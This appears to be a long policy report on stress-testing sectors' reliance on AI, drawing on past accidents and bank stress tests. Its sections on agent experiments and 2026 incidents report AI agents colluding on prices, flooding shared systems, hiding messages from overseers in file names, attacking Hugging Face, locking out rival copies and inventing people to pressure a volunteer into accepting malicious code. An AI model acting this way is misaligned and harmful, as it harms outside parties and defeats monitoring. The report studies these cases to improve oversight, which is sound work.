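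The sequence of events in this accident was hard to imagine in advance, but by 1979 it had a precedent. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then recommended new instructions for operators, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

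Perrow's argument applies to some uses of AI more than others. A model that blocks payments automatically is tightly coupled to the payment system, while a bank that reviews its loan model every quarter has time to correct it. The theory is also hard to test, because Perrow gives no measure of how much complexity is too much. Todd La Porte and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed much of this safety record to constant training and to giving junior staff the authority to stop an operation.

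Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to have AI agents respond first when software fails and call in a person only if they cannot fix the fault. Hochstein expects strange incidents, since the agents would be controlling the system and may be the most complex software anyone has built. Test organisers should therefore include monitoring agents and automatic switching among the possible causes of failure.

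Scenario tests can avoid part of Perrow's problem by starting from the harm rather than its cause, as the Investment Association recommends. If hospital staff learn only that the AI's ranking of patients will be unreliable for the next 12 hours, the exercise tests their fallback whatever the cause. The exercise would miss a cause that also disables the fallback, so the inventory of shared suppliers still matters.

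### Too many combinations

Suppose a sector has 20 AI systems, each of which can fail in three ways. The systems form 190 pairs, and each pair can fail in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, which makes 1,710 combinations. They also form 1,140 groups of three, each with 27 combinations, which makes 30,780. An organiser who ran one exercise every working day would need almost seven years to test the pairs and 123 years to test the groups of three. If the order of the failures matters, the groups of three have six times as many combinations.

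Computer simulations can test far more combinations. If each simulation takes ten minutes, 100 machines can run all 30,780 triples in about 51 hours. A random sample may be enough to find a weakness. If 31 of the triples are harmful, about one in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has a 96% chance of including at least one. But it would include only three of the 31 on average, so it could not show that the sector was safe.

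A more basic problem is that these numbers are counts of component failures, and in an interaction failure no component has failed. In Virginia in 2024, the power line's equipment and the data centres' counters all worked as their owners had set them. To find such cases, testers have to vary normal behaviour, such as settings, timing and the order of actions.

In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues tested a prototype system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Their program simulated encounters between aircraft and varied chance elements such as the pilots' manoeuvres. It used earlier results to search for sequences that were both likely and close to a collision, and found near-collisions much more efficiently than random simulation did. A financial authority could search in the same way for the sequence of ordinary events most likely to stop payments, but only within the market it had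 simulated.

When AI agents have real tools and some freedom, they behave in ways that simulation designers don't have to script. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, agents that sold the same goods agreed on minimum prices through a private channel. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

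Such experiments can also reveal odd behaviour in a single agent. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email program to keep a secret. A scenario writer would probably not think of that. The paper also describes agents that got stuck in loops and used resources without limit, which could overload a service that other organisations share.

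### Systems that change between tests

Even a complete search would soon be out of date. If each of the 20 systems gets a new version every three months, the sector has 80 changes a year, about 13 of them during a two-month exercise. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that agents that keep learning also complicate validation, because their behaviour can change without a new release.

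Another Anthropic experiment shows how much results can depend on the model version. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different computer language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. In 120 runs per model, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Testing the older models would have led to overly pessimistic predictions about Mythos 5. The improvement was not steady, though, because some of the more capable models locked the other copies out before making peace.

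A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and firms can adapt by preparing for last year's scenario. Reed and colleagues argue that risks from combined technologies may not appear until someone uses the finished system. They say that regulation assumes firms can predict the risks they create, and that autonomous AI weakens this assumption.

Organisers can automate some tests and repeat them after every major update. Breeden has called for supervisors to stress-test disruptions at several firms as models evolve, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*. Organisers can also test limits set outside the model, which change more slowly than the model does. In the queue experiment, a cap of one request a minute for each agent would have prevented the flood, whichever model the agents ran on. Limits on what an agent can spend or access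 work the same way, and Nagaraj and Lee favour this kind of prevention where monitoring comes too late.

### Which test in 2009 could have found the Flash Crash?

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a good test of these arguments, because the programs involved were simple and US regulators later reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second. According to the joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

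High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Suppose 10,000 contracts normally change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 a minute, even though no more investors want to buy. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. The firm using it had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

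The fall spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at one cent. The table lists tests that somebody could have run in 2009.

| Test | What it would probably have shown | What it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress test of bank capital | Whether banks could absorb a recession | Anything that happens within an afternoon |
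| Trial of the selling program on recorded prices | The program sells 9% of volume, as designed | Its effect on volume and prices |
| Tabletop exercise with exchanges and trading firms | Some buyers would withdraw on a nervous day | The speed, and probably the selling program |
| Simulated market with copies of the firms' programs | Sales and volume can drive each other up | The spread to shares, if it covered only futures |
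| Sudden loss of buyers, with no cause given | Shares can trade at absurd prices without a pause | Why the buyers left |

The simulated market comes closest to predicting the crash. But in 2009 no authority had copies of the trading firms' programs, and the organisers would have had to choose this selling program, with these settings, from a great many. Mark Paddrik and colleagues published a simulation in 2012 that reproduced a similar crash, but by then they knew what to include.

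The last test in the table did not require such insight. Exchanges required market makers to quote prices at all times, and many kept placeholder offers to buy at a cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Anyone who asked what would happen if the real buyers left would have found that those offers were the next to be filled. They might also have noticed that no rule paused trading in a single share that was falling fast. Regulators introduced such a pause in June 2010 and banned the placeholder quotes that December, but they could have done both a year earlier without foreseeing the crash.

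The futures market's recovery also began with a general safeguard. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied. The exchange had designed the pause for a different problem, a chain of "stop" orders, which sell when the price falls to a set level. The pause worked because it responded to price movements, whatever their cause.

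Experts still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers dispute how much his orders mattered. If specialists with complete trading records cannot settle this, it is unreasonable to expect a scenario writer to have described the crash beforehand. But the general danger was already known. After the 1987 crash, a presidential commission had blamed programs that sold more as prices fell.

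### The agent incidents of 2026

The Bank of England's November report, in discussing the difficulty of controlling agents, singly and in groups, refers to incidents without naming them. The most likely are two that became public after the Bank's July report, at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses both.

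In the OpenAI case, agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Anderson explains that the agents hid messages in file names on an internal OpenAI system. Agents copied methods from one another, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

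The AISI case was smaller. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented people to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Group behaviour was a minor part of the incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, although AISI was assessing the agents separately.

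In both cases, individual agents were already misbehaving, so neither is a pure interaction failure. Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. But contact with other agents gave it new methods and a justification. A clearer example of harmless parts combining to cause harm is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group split the work into innocent-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude. That was a deliberate attack, however, rather than an accident.

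Existing tests would probably have missed the group behaviour. According to Anderson, developers' published safety reports contain very few tests of several agents together, and Ross and colleagues argue that tests of individual models cannot reveal how a group will behave. In OpenAI's case, the agents seem to have looked for others mainly when they were stuck, and an agent tested alone would have found no others. Insurance Journal reports that the Bank of England's work on AI agents will focus on herding. A herding simulation shows whether agents make the same decision from the same news, but it gives them no file names to leave messages in. Breeden said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

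A test like the Bank's 2027 exercise could still cover the consequences. A bank that practises losing a software supplier to a break-in learns much the same lessons whether the intruders are a criminal gang or 700 AI agents.

Both incidents also happened during tests designed to measure hacking skill. The tests exposed behaviour that the designers had not planned for because the agents had realistic tools and, in AISI's case, open access to the internet. The same conditions made the tests dangerous. If AISI had blocked internet access and reset everything between runs, the later agents could not have found the earlier agent's accounts, and nobody would have learned that they would use them. Organisers who want this information need to run many agents for days in a sealed copy of the shared environment. They also need more than a few runs, since only nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved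 unauthorised action.

### From near miss to new scenario

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A test organiser who had heard about that alert could have written a realistic scenario about coordinating agents weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

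Near misses are valuable because they usually outnumber disasters, but only if people recognise them. If a weakness causes nine harmless incidents for every harmful one, there is a 90% chance that the first incident is harmless. If staff recognise only one in five of the harmless incidents as a warning, their chance of recognising one before the first harmful incident falls to 64%.

Unforeseen interactions are harder to recognise when the agents belong to different firms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists open problems even for agents that one organisation controls. When a bank's agent trades with another bank's agent, each bank has only half the record. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If firms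 attached those details to every transaction, a regulator could reconstruct a strange exchange between agents even if it did no damage.

There is some evidence that basing tests on incidents works. Anthropic based its experiment with the three rival agents on behaviour it had seen in real use. The experiment showed how far such a conflict could escalate, which the original observation may not have shown.

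### Evidence on prediction, weaknesses and response

The evidence that stress tests predict failures is poor. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), a BIS paper by Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, concluded that tests of whole banking systems had failed as early warnings before the 2008 crisis and had given policymakers a false sense of security. In August 2008, for example, an IMF assessment reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

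Borio and colleagues argue that a financial system can look strongest just before a crisis, because rising prices and easy credit make borrowers seem safe, and models fitted to those years predict small losses. They also criticise the models for leaving out most of the feedback between banks and the economy. Newer exercises such as the SWES include more of that feedback, but better models do not solve the problem that risks look small in good years. A long run without serious faults would likewise make a shared AI service look safe while more organisations came to rely on it.

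General warnings have a better record than specific forecasts. Anderson writes of the recent agent incidents that "none of this was unanticipated", and cites a 2025 report in which Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals or abilities that no single agent had. But they did not predict which company, month or hidden channel would be involved. AISI, whose staff study such risks, did not anticipate how severe its own incident would be. Organisers can use general warnings to choose what to test, as long as nobody treats the resulting scenario as a forecast.

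The evidence that tests find weaknesses is much stronger. The first SWES found the missing lenders, and the search by Lee and colleagues found near-collisions before the aircraft system entered service. In both cases the testers could name something to fix. But we cannot tell from these findings how many weaknesses the tests missed, and finding no problems is weak evidence of safety when a test left out a supplier or a channel between agents.

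The evidence that exercises help people respond to unforeseen failures is encouraging but indirect. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs, the discussions that teams hold after an exercise or a real task. Debriefs improved later performance by about 25% on average. Most of those teams went on to do similar work, so the result does not establish that practice helps with an unfamiliar failure.

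AISI's incident suggests that general safeguards might help with unforeseen AI behaviour. Its security team had no monitoring designed for agents that go beyond their task, but general monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Detection was too slow, however, as the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

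Foresight does not guarantee a good response either. In July 2004, US officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans and stranded many people. Hurricane Katrina did much the same 13 months later. Some of the plans from the exercise were still unfinished, and the rescue was slow and disorganised.

Organisers could measure whether practice carries over to an unfamiliar failure. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same triage model, and ten of them, chosen at random, rehearse an outage. Some months later, all 20 take part in an unannounced simulation in which the model stays online but ranks patients wrongly. If the ten that rehearsed start checking patients by hand sooner than the others, their practice has carried over. If they notice the fault no earlier, the hospitals need to practise detecting faults as well as switching to manual checks.

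## Judging the results and acting on them

A count of passes and fails is the easiest result to report, but it is hard to act on. If 12 of 40 banks fail a test, the right remedy depends on why they failed, and how serious the result is depends on how many payments they handle.

### Reading a result

Organisers should report which impact tolerance each participant breached, and when. In the Monday scenario, a hospital needs to get better at spotting errors if it breaches its tolerance at 06:30 because the model ranks patients wrongly. It needs more nurses if the breach comes 45 minutes after it switches to manual triage. If six hospitals breach their tolerances within minutes of one another, organisers should look for something the hospitals share, such as a staffing agency.

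They also need to know how much the result depends on their assumptions. The bank in the earlier payments example had a six-hour outage and cleared its backlog at 7:30 p.m., an hour and a half after its deadline. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time by 20%.

| Change | Backlog cleared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7:30 p.m. | Fail |
| Staff check 600 payments an hour instead of 500 | 7:12 p.m. | Fail |
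| The restored service checks 4,800 an hour instead of 4,000 | 6:13 p.m. | Fail |
| 1,600 payments arrive each hour instead of 2,000 | 5:45 p.m. | Pass |
| The outage lasts 4.8 hours instead of 6 | 5:24 p.m. | Pass |

Faster staff barely help this bank, while a slightly shorter outage turns a fail into a pass. But the organisers guessed the length of the outage, so the fail is not a reliable result. It is more useful to report that the bank can cope with an outage of up to about 5.1 hours. Passes should also be reported with their limits, because a bank that passes by ten minutes is in much the same position as one that fails by ten minutes.

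### How tests of known risks go wrong

Even a test of a well-understood risk can give false comfort. A reviewer can look for these signs.

| Flaw | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| The scenario is too mild | Almost everyone passes, or the scenario leaves out the event that people in the sector fear most |
| The model's parameters are out of date | Its forecasts keep missing in the same direction |
| Participants assume that their own fallback works | The pass depends on an action nobody has tried |
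| Everyone relies on the same remedy | Nobody has added up the participants' requests to each supplier |
| Participants prepare only for the test | Results are good for the published scenario but collapse when the organisers change a detail |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee US home loans, and in mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. In 2002 their regulator began using a stress test to set how much capital they needed. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) recounts that prominent economists put the risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard. Both reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government judged both insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from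 the US Treasury.

The regulator had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, borrowers who had put down less than 10% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the model's forecast.

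Frame and colleagues reran the test on the companies' main type of mortgage. The regulator required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans' value against this risk, so an estimated loss above that should have been a warning.

| Model | First estimate above 0.45% | Estimated loss when the government took control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
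| The same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Updated, with extra data such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% |

The loans and the scenario are the same in each row, but the largest loss is seven times the smallest. A single published figure would not have shown this range. The researchers used a commercial sample of loans because they did not have the regulator's data, so the figures are approximate.

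The scenario was also too mild. The regulator assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by almost 18%. Frame and colleagues criticise it for assuming that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. They do not blame it for missing a fall without precedent in the national data. If the regulator had used the actual path of prices and the best of the three models, the estimated loss would have passed the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

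The test also covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's audit office had advised against adding future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. That is a fair objection to a single forecast, but a regulator could have tested several. Organisers of an AI test must likewise decide whether to rely on last year's inventory when firms are quickly adding new uses.

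### European banks that passed

In 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion, although analysts had estimated up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. The scenario did not include the event investors feared, a government defaulting on its debt. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) adds that banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but not their much larger long-term holdings.

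Allied Irish Banks passed its stress test with €352 million to spare, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. But RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the result assumed the bank would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. A shortfall of 5% would have been €370 million, more than the bank's margin.

In March 2011, after a tougher national test, the Irish central bank told Allied Irish, Bank of Ireland and two smaller lenders to raise a total of €24 billion, as ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* reported. That was almost seven times the combined shortfall the European test had found across 91 banks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the European test's error, because the Irish test had a higher pass mark and covered three years instead of two.

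European supervisors made their next test harder, with a deeper recession and a stricter definition of capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, still passed. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) put Dexia's capital ratio under the adverse scenario at 10.4%, more than twice the 5% benchmark. The results came out on 15 July 2011, and on 10 October Belgium nationalised Dexia's Belgian arm for €4 billion.

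Dexia ran short of cash. It relied heavily on short-term borrowing and needed €96 billion of it in September 2011, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Belgium, France, Luxembourg*, a Yale University case study. It also faced €44 billion of margin calls on interest-rate contracts. The European test measured capital, so testing against a deeper recession would not have revealed the cash problem. Similarly, an AI test that measures only recovery time would miss wrong answers.

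The European Commission replied that Dexia's pass did not discredit the test, because debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, since a stress test is meant to show what happens when conditions deteriorate. The Irish authorities had already drawn a better lesson. Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) describes a separate review of banks' funding alongside the capital test, with targets to make the banks less dependent on short-term borrowing.

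### Fallbacks in the payment system

A survey of 25 central banks by the think tank OMFIF and the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient, published on 1 December 2026, suggests that many countries lack a fallback for payments. More than 70% of the banks thought that a 24-hour failure of their country's biggest payment provider would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Only 8% said that offline payments, which work without a connection, would be widely available. The rest split evenly between those expecting no offline payments and those expecting only limited or proprietary ones (Jones, 2026, *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*).

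Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. Some "offline" services can record a purchase without a connection but need one later to move the money. Tronco cites US Federal Reserve staff, who in 2024 found no evidence of a fully offline digital payment system in operation. Test organisers should therefore ask how many hours an offline service can run before it has to reconnect.

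The obvious alternative is cash. Each bank's plan to fall back on it could look sound by itself but fail if every bank relies on cash at once. The survey report warns that cash machines and distribution networks may not cope with a surge in demand. If a town's machines hold enough cash for two normal days and people withdraw it at five times the usual rate, the machines will be empty in under ten hours, long before a 24-hour outage ends.

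The survey is limited evidence because it is small and records what central banks believe about their fallbacks, not how those fallbacks performed in a test. Giesecke+Devrient also has a stake in the subject, since its *Report by G+D and OMFIF* (2025) urged central banks to issue digital currencies, a remedy the new survey report recommends. Still, central banks have little reason to understate their own countries' preparations.

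Denmark's central bank is developing a dormant emergency bank and a backup system for card payments (O'Dwyer, 2026, *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks*). Baltic authorities are strengthening payment systems against power and telecoms failures (Thiffault, 2026, *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*). These projects are designed for attacks, but the same fallbacks could help if a faulty AI model blocked payments. Organisers would have to check that the backup does not use the same model to screen for fraud.

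### Whether to publish the results

Supporters of publishing results argue that it puts pressure on weak firms and on the authority. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, publishing can reduce uncertainty about individual banks and give authorities the legitimacy to deal with weak ones. Publishing also lets outsiders check the work. After the 2011 European test, supervisors released detailed figures on each bank's holdings of government debt, so analysts who thought the scenario was too mild could try a harsher one.

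The case for confidentiality is that supervisors can test more severe scenarios without frightening the public about unlikely events. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that authorities generally choose less extreme scenarios when they intend to publish the results. A published list of hospitals without a working fallback would also help an attacker, as a full inventory would.

Publishing the method also has drawbacks. US law required the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to disclose its test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and the regulator published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues argue that this made the test slow and politically difficult to change, and turned it into a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to improve their own risk management and could take risks that the model did not capture.

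Publication worked better in the United States in 2009, when supervisors released the results for 19 large banks. The Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, which Frame and colleagues consider critical to the test's credibility. Money can fill a capital gap within weeks, but a hospital may need months to train staff or connect a second AI model, so naming it on the day of the test would expose the weakness long before anyone could fix it.

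It therefore makes sense to publish results for the whole sector promptly, along with the assumptions and what the test left out. The authority can withhold names and technical details until a fixed deadline for repairs. It should also change some details of the scenario each time and keep them secret until the exercise. An independent auditor should see everything, so that confidentiality does not hide a poor test. One precedent is the European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019), which credited the European tests with disclosing an "unparalleled amount of information" but criticised them for leaving out certain risky banks.

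### Matching the action to the finding

| Finding | Action | How to check that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fallback fails or takes too long to start | Test it regularly with real work | Measure the switching time on a busy day |
| Staff are slow or make mistakes when they work by hand | Schedule regular shifts without the AI | Hold an unannounced drill |
| An AI agent does harm before anyone can stop it | Limit its total activity and delay irreversible actions | Calculate the most harm it could do before a person steps in |
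| Several participants overload the same fallback | Add spare capacity or agree who goes first | Send the combined load to the fallback |
| One provider's failure causes most of the breaches | Arrange a second provider with separate hosting | Repeat the test without the first provider |
| Many firms depend on a provider that will not take part or share information | Designate it as a critical third party | See whether its engineers join the next test |

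A remedy that doesn't match the failure can waste a lot of money. If hospitals took nine hours to notice that a model was ranking patients wrongly, a second provider would not help them notice sooner unless they ran both models and compared the answers. King reported that one cloud failure had disrupted several UK banks at once. A second provider was a more relevant remedy in that case, because the fault was obvious and the banks needed somewhere else to run their services.

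Limits on autonomy often cost little. The agent in the earlier example could wrongly block up to £168 million of payments in a week. If the bank requires a human check after the agent has blocked £2 million, the same fault can wrongly block at most £2 million before the check. The bank would need to set the limit above the agent's normal daily total, or staff would soon get used to approving every request.

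Spare capacity is more expensive, and an agreed order of priority can replace some of it. In the earlier example of three AI providers, A handled half of a sector's requests, and its two rivals had room for only a quarter of A's load. To take all of it, the rivals would need about 60% more capacity. But if only a fifth of A's requests serve critical functions, the rivals can already take those, as long as A's other requests wait. The participants have to agree on the order in advance, because during an outage each will consider its own requests urgent.

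Designation suits a problem that many firms share and cannot solve through their contracts, but it would be excessive if one bank had failed to test its backup. Designation takes about six months in the UK, so firms also need a temporary measure, such as a contract that requires the provider to report faults promptly.

Remedies can have second-round effects. Frame and colleagues note that an earlier warning about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have left the regulator with unpleasant choices, because forcing them to lend less or charge more could have deepened the housing crisis. Similarly, if a regulator tells forty firms to find a second AI provider within a month, most may choose the same one. The regulator can stagger the deadlines and then rerun the original scenario with the remedies in place.

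### A checklist for reviewing another body's test

1. **Outcome.** Did the organisers set the tolerances before the test, and do they cover wrong answers as well as lost service?
2. **Coverage.** Which providers, firms and sectors were missing, and what did the organisers assume about them?
3. **Severity.** How does the scenario compare with the worst real incident, and does it include what people in the sector fear most?
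4. **Data.** How old are the inventory and the model's parameters, and how well did last year's forecasts turn out?
5. **Sensitivity.** Which assumption, changed by 20%, would reverse the result?
6. **Fallbacks.** Who has used each one under real load, and did anyone add up the demand on those that several participants share?
7. **Surprise.** What did participants know in advance, and would they still pass if the organisers changed a detail?
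8. **Follow-up.** Does each serious finding have a remedy, a named person, a deadline and a date for a retest?
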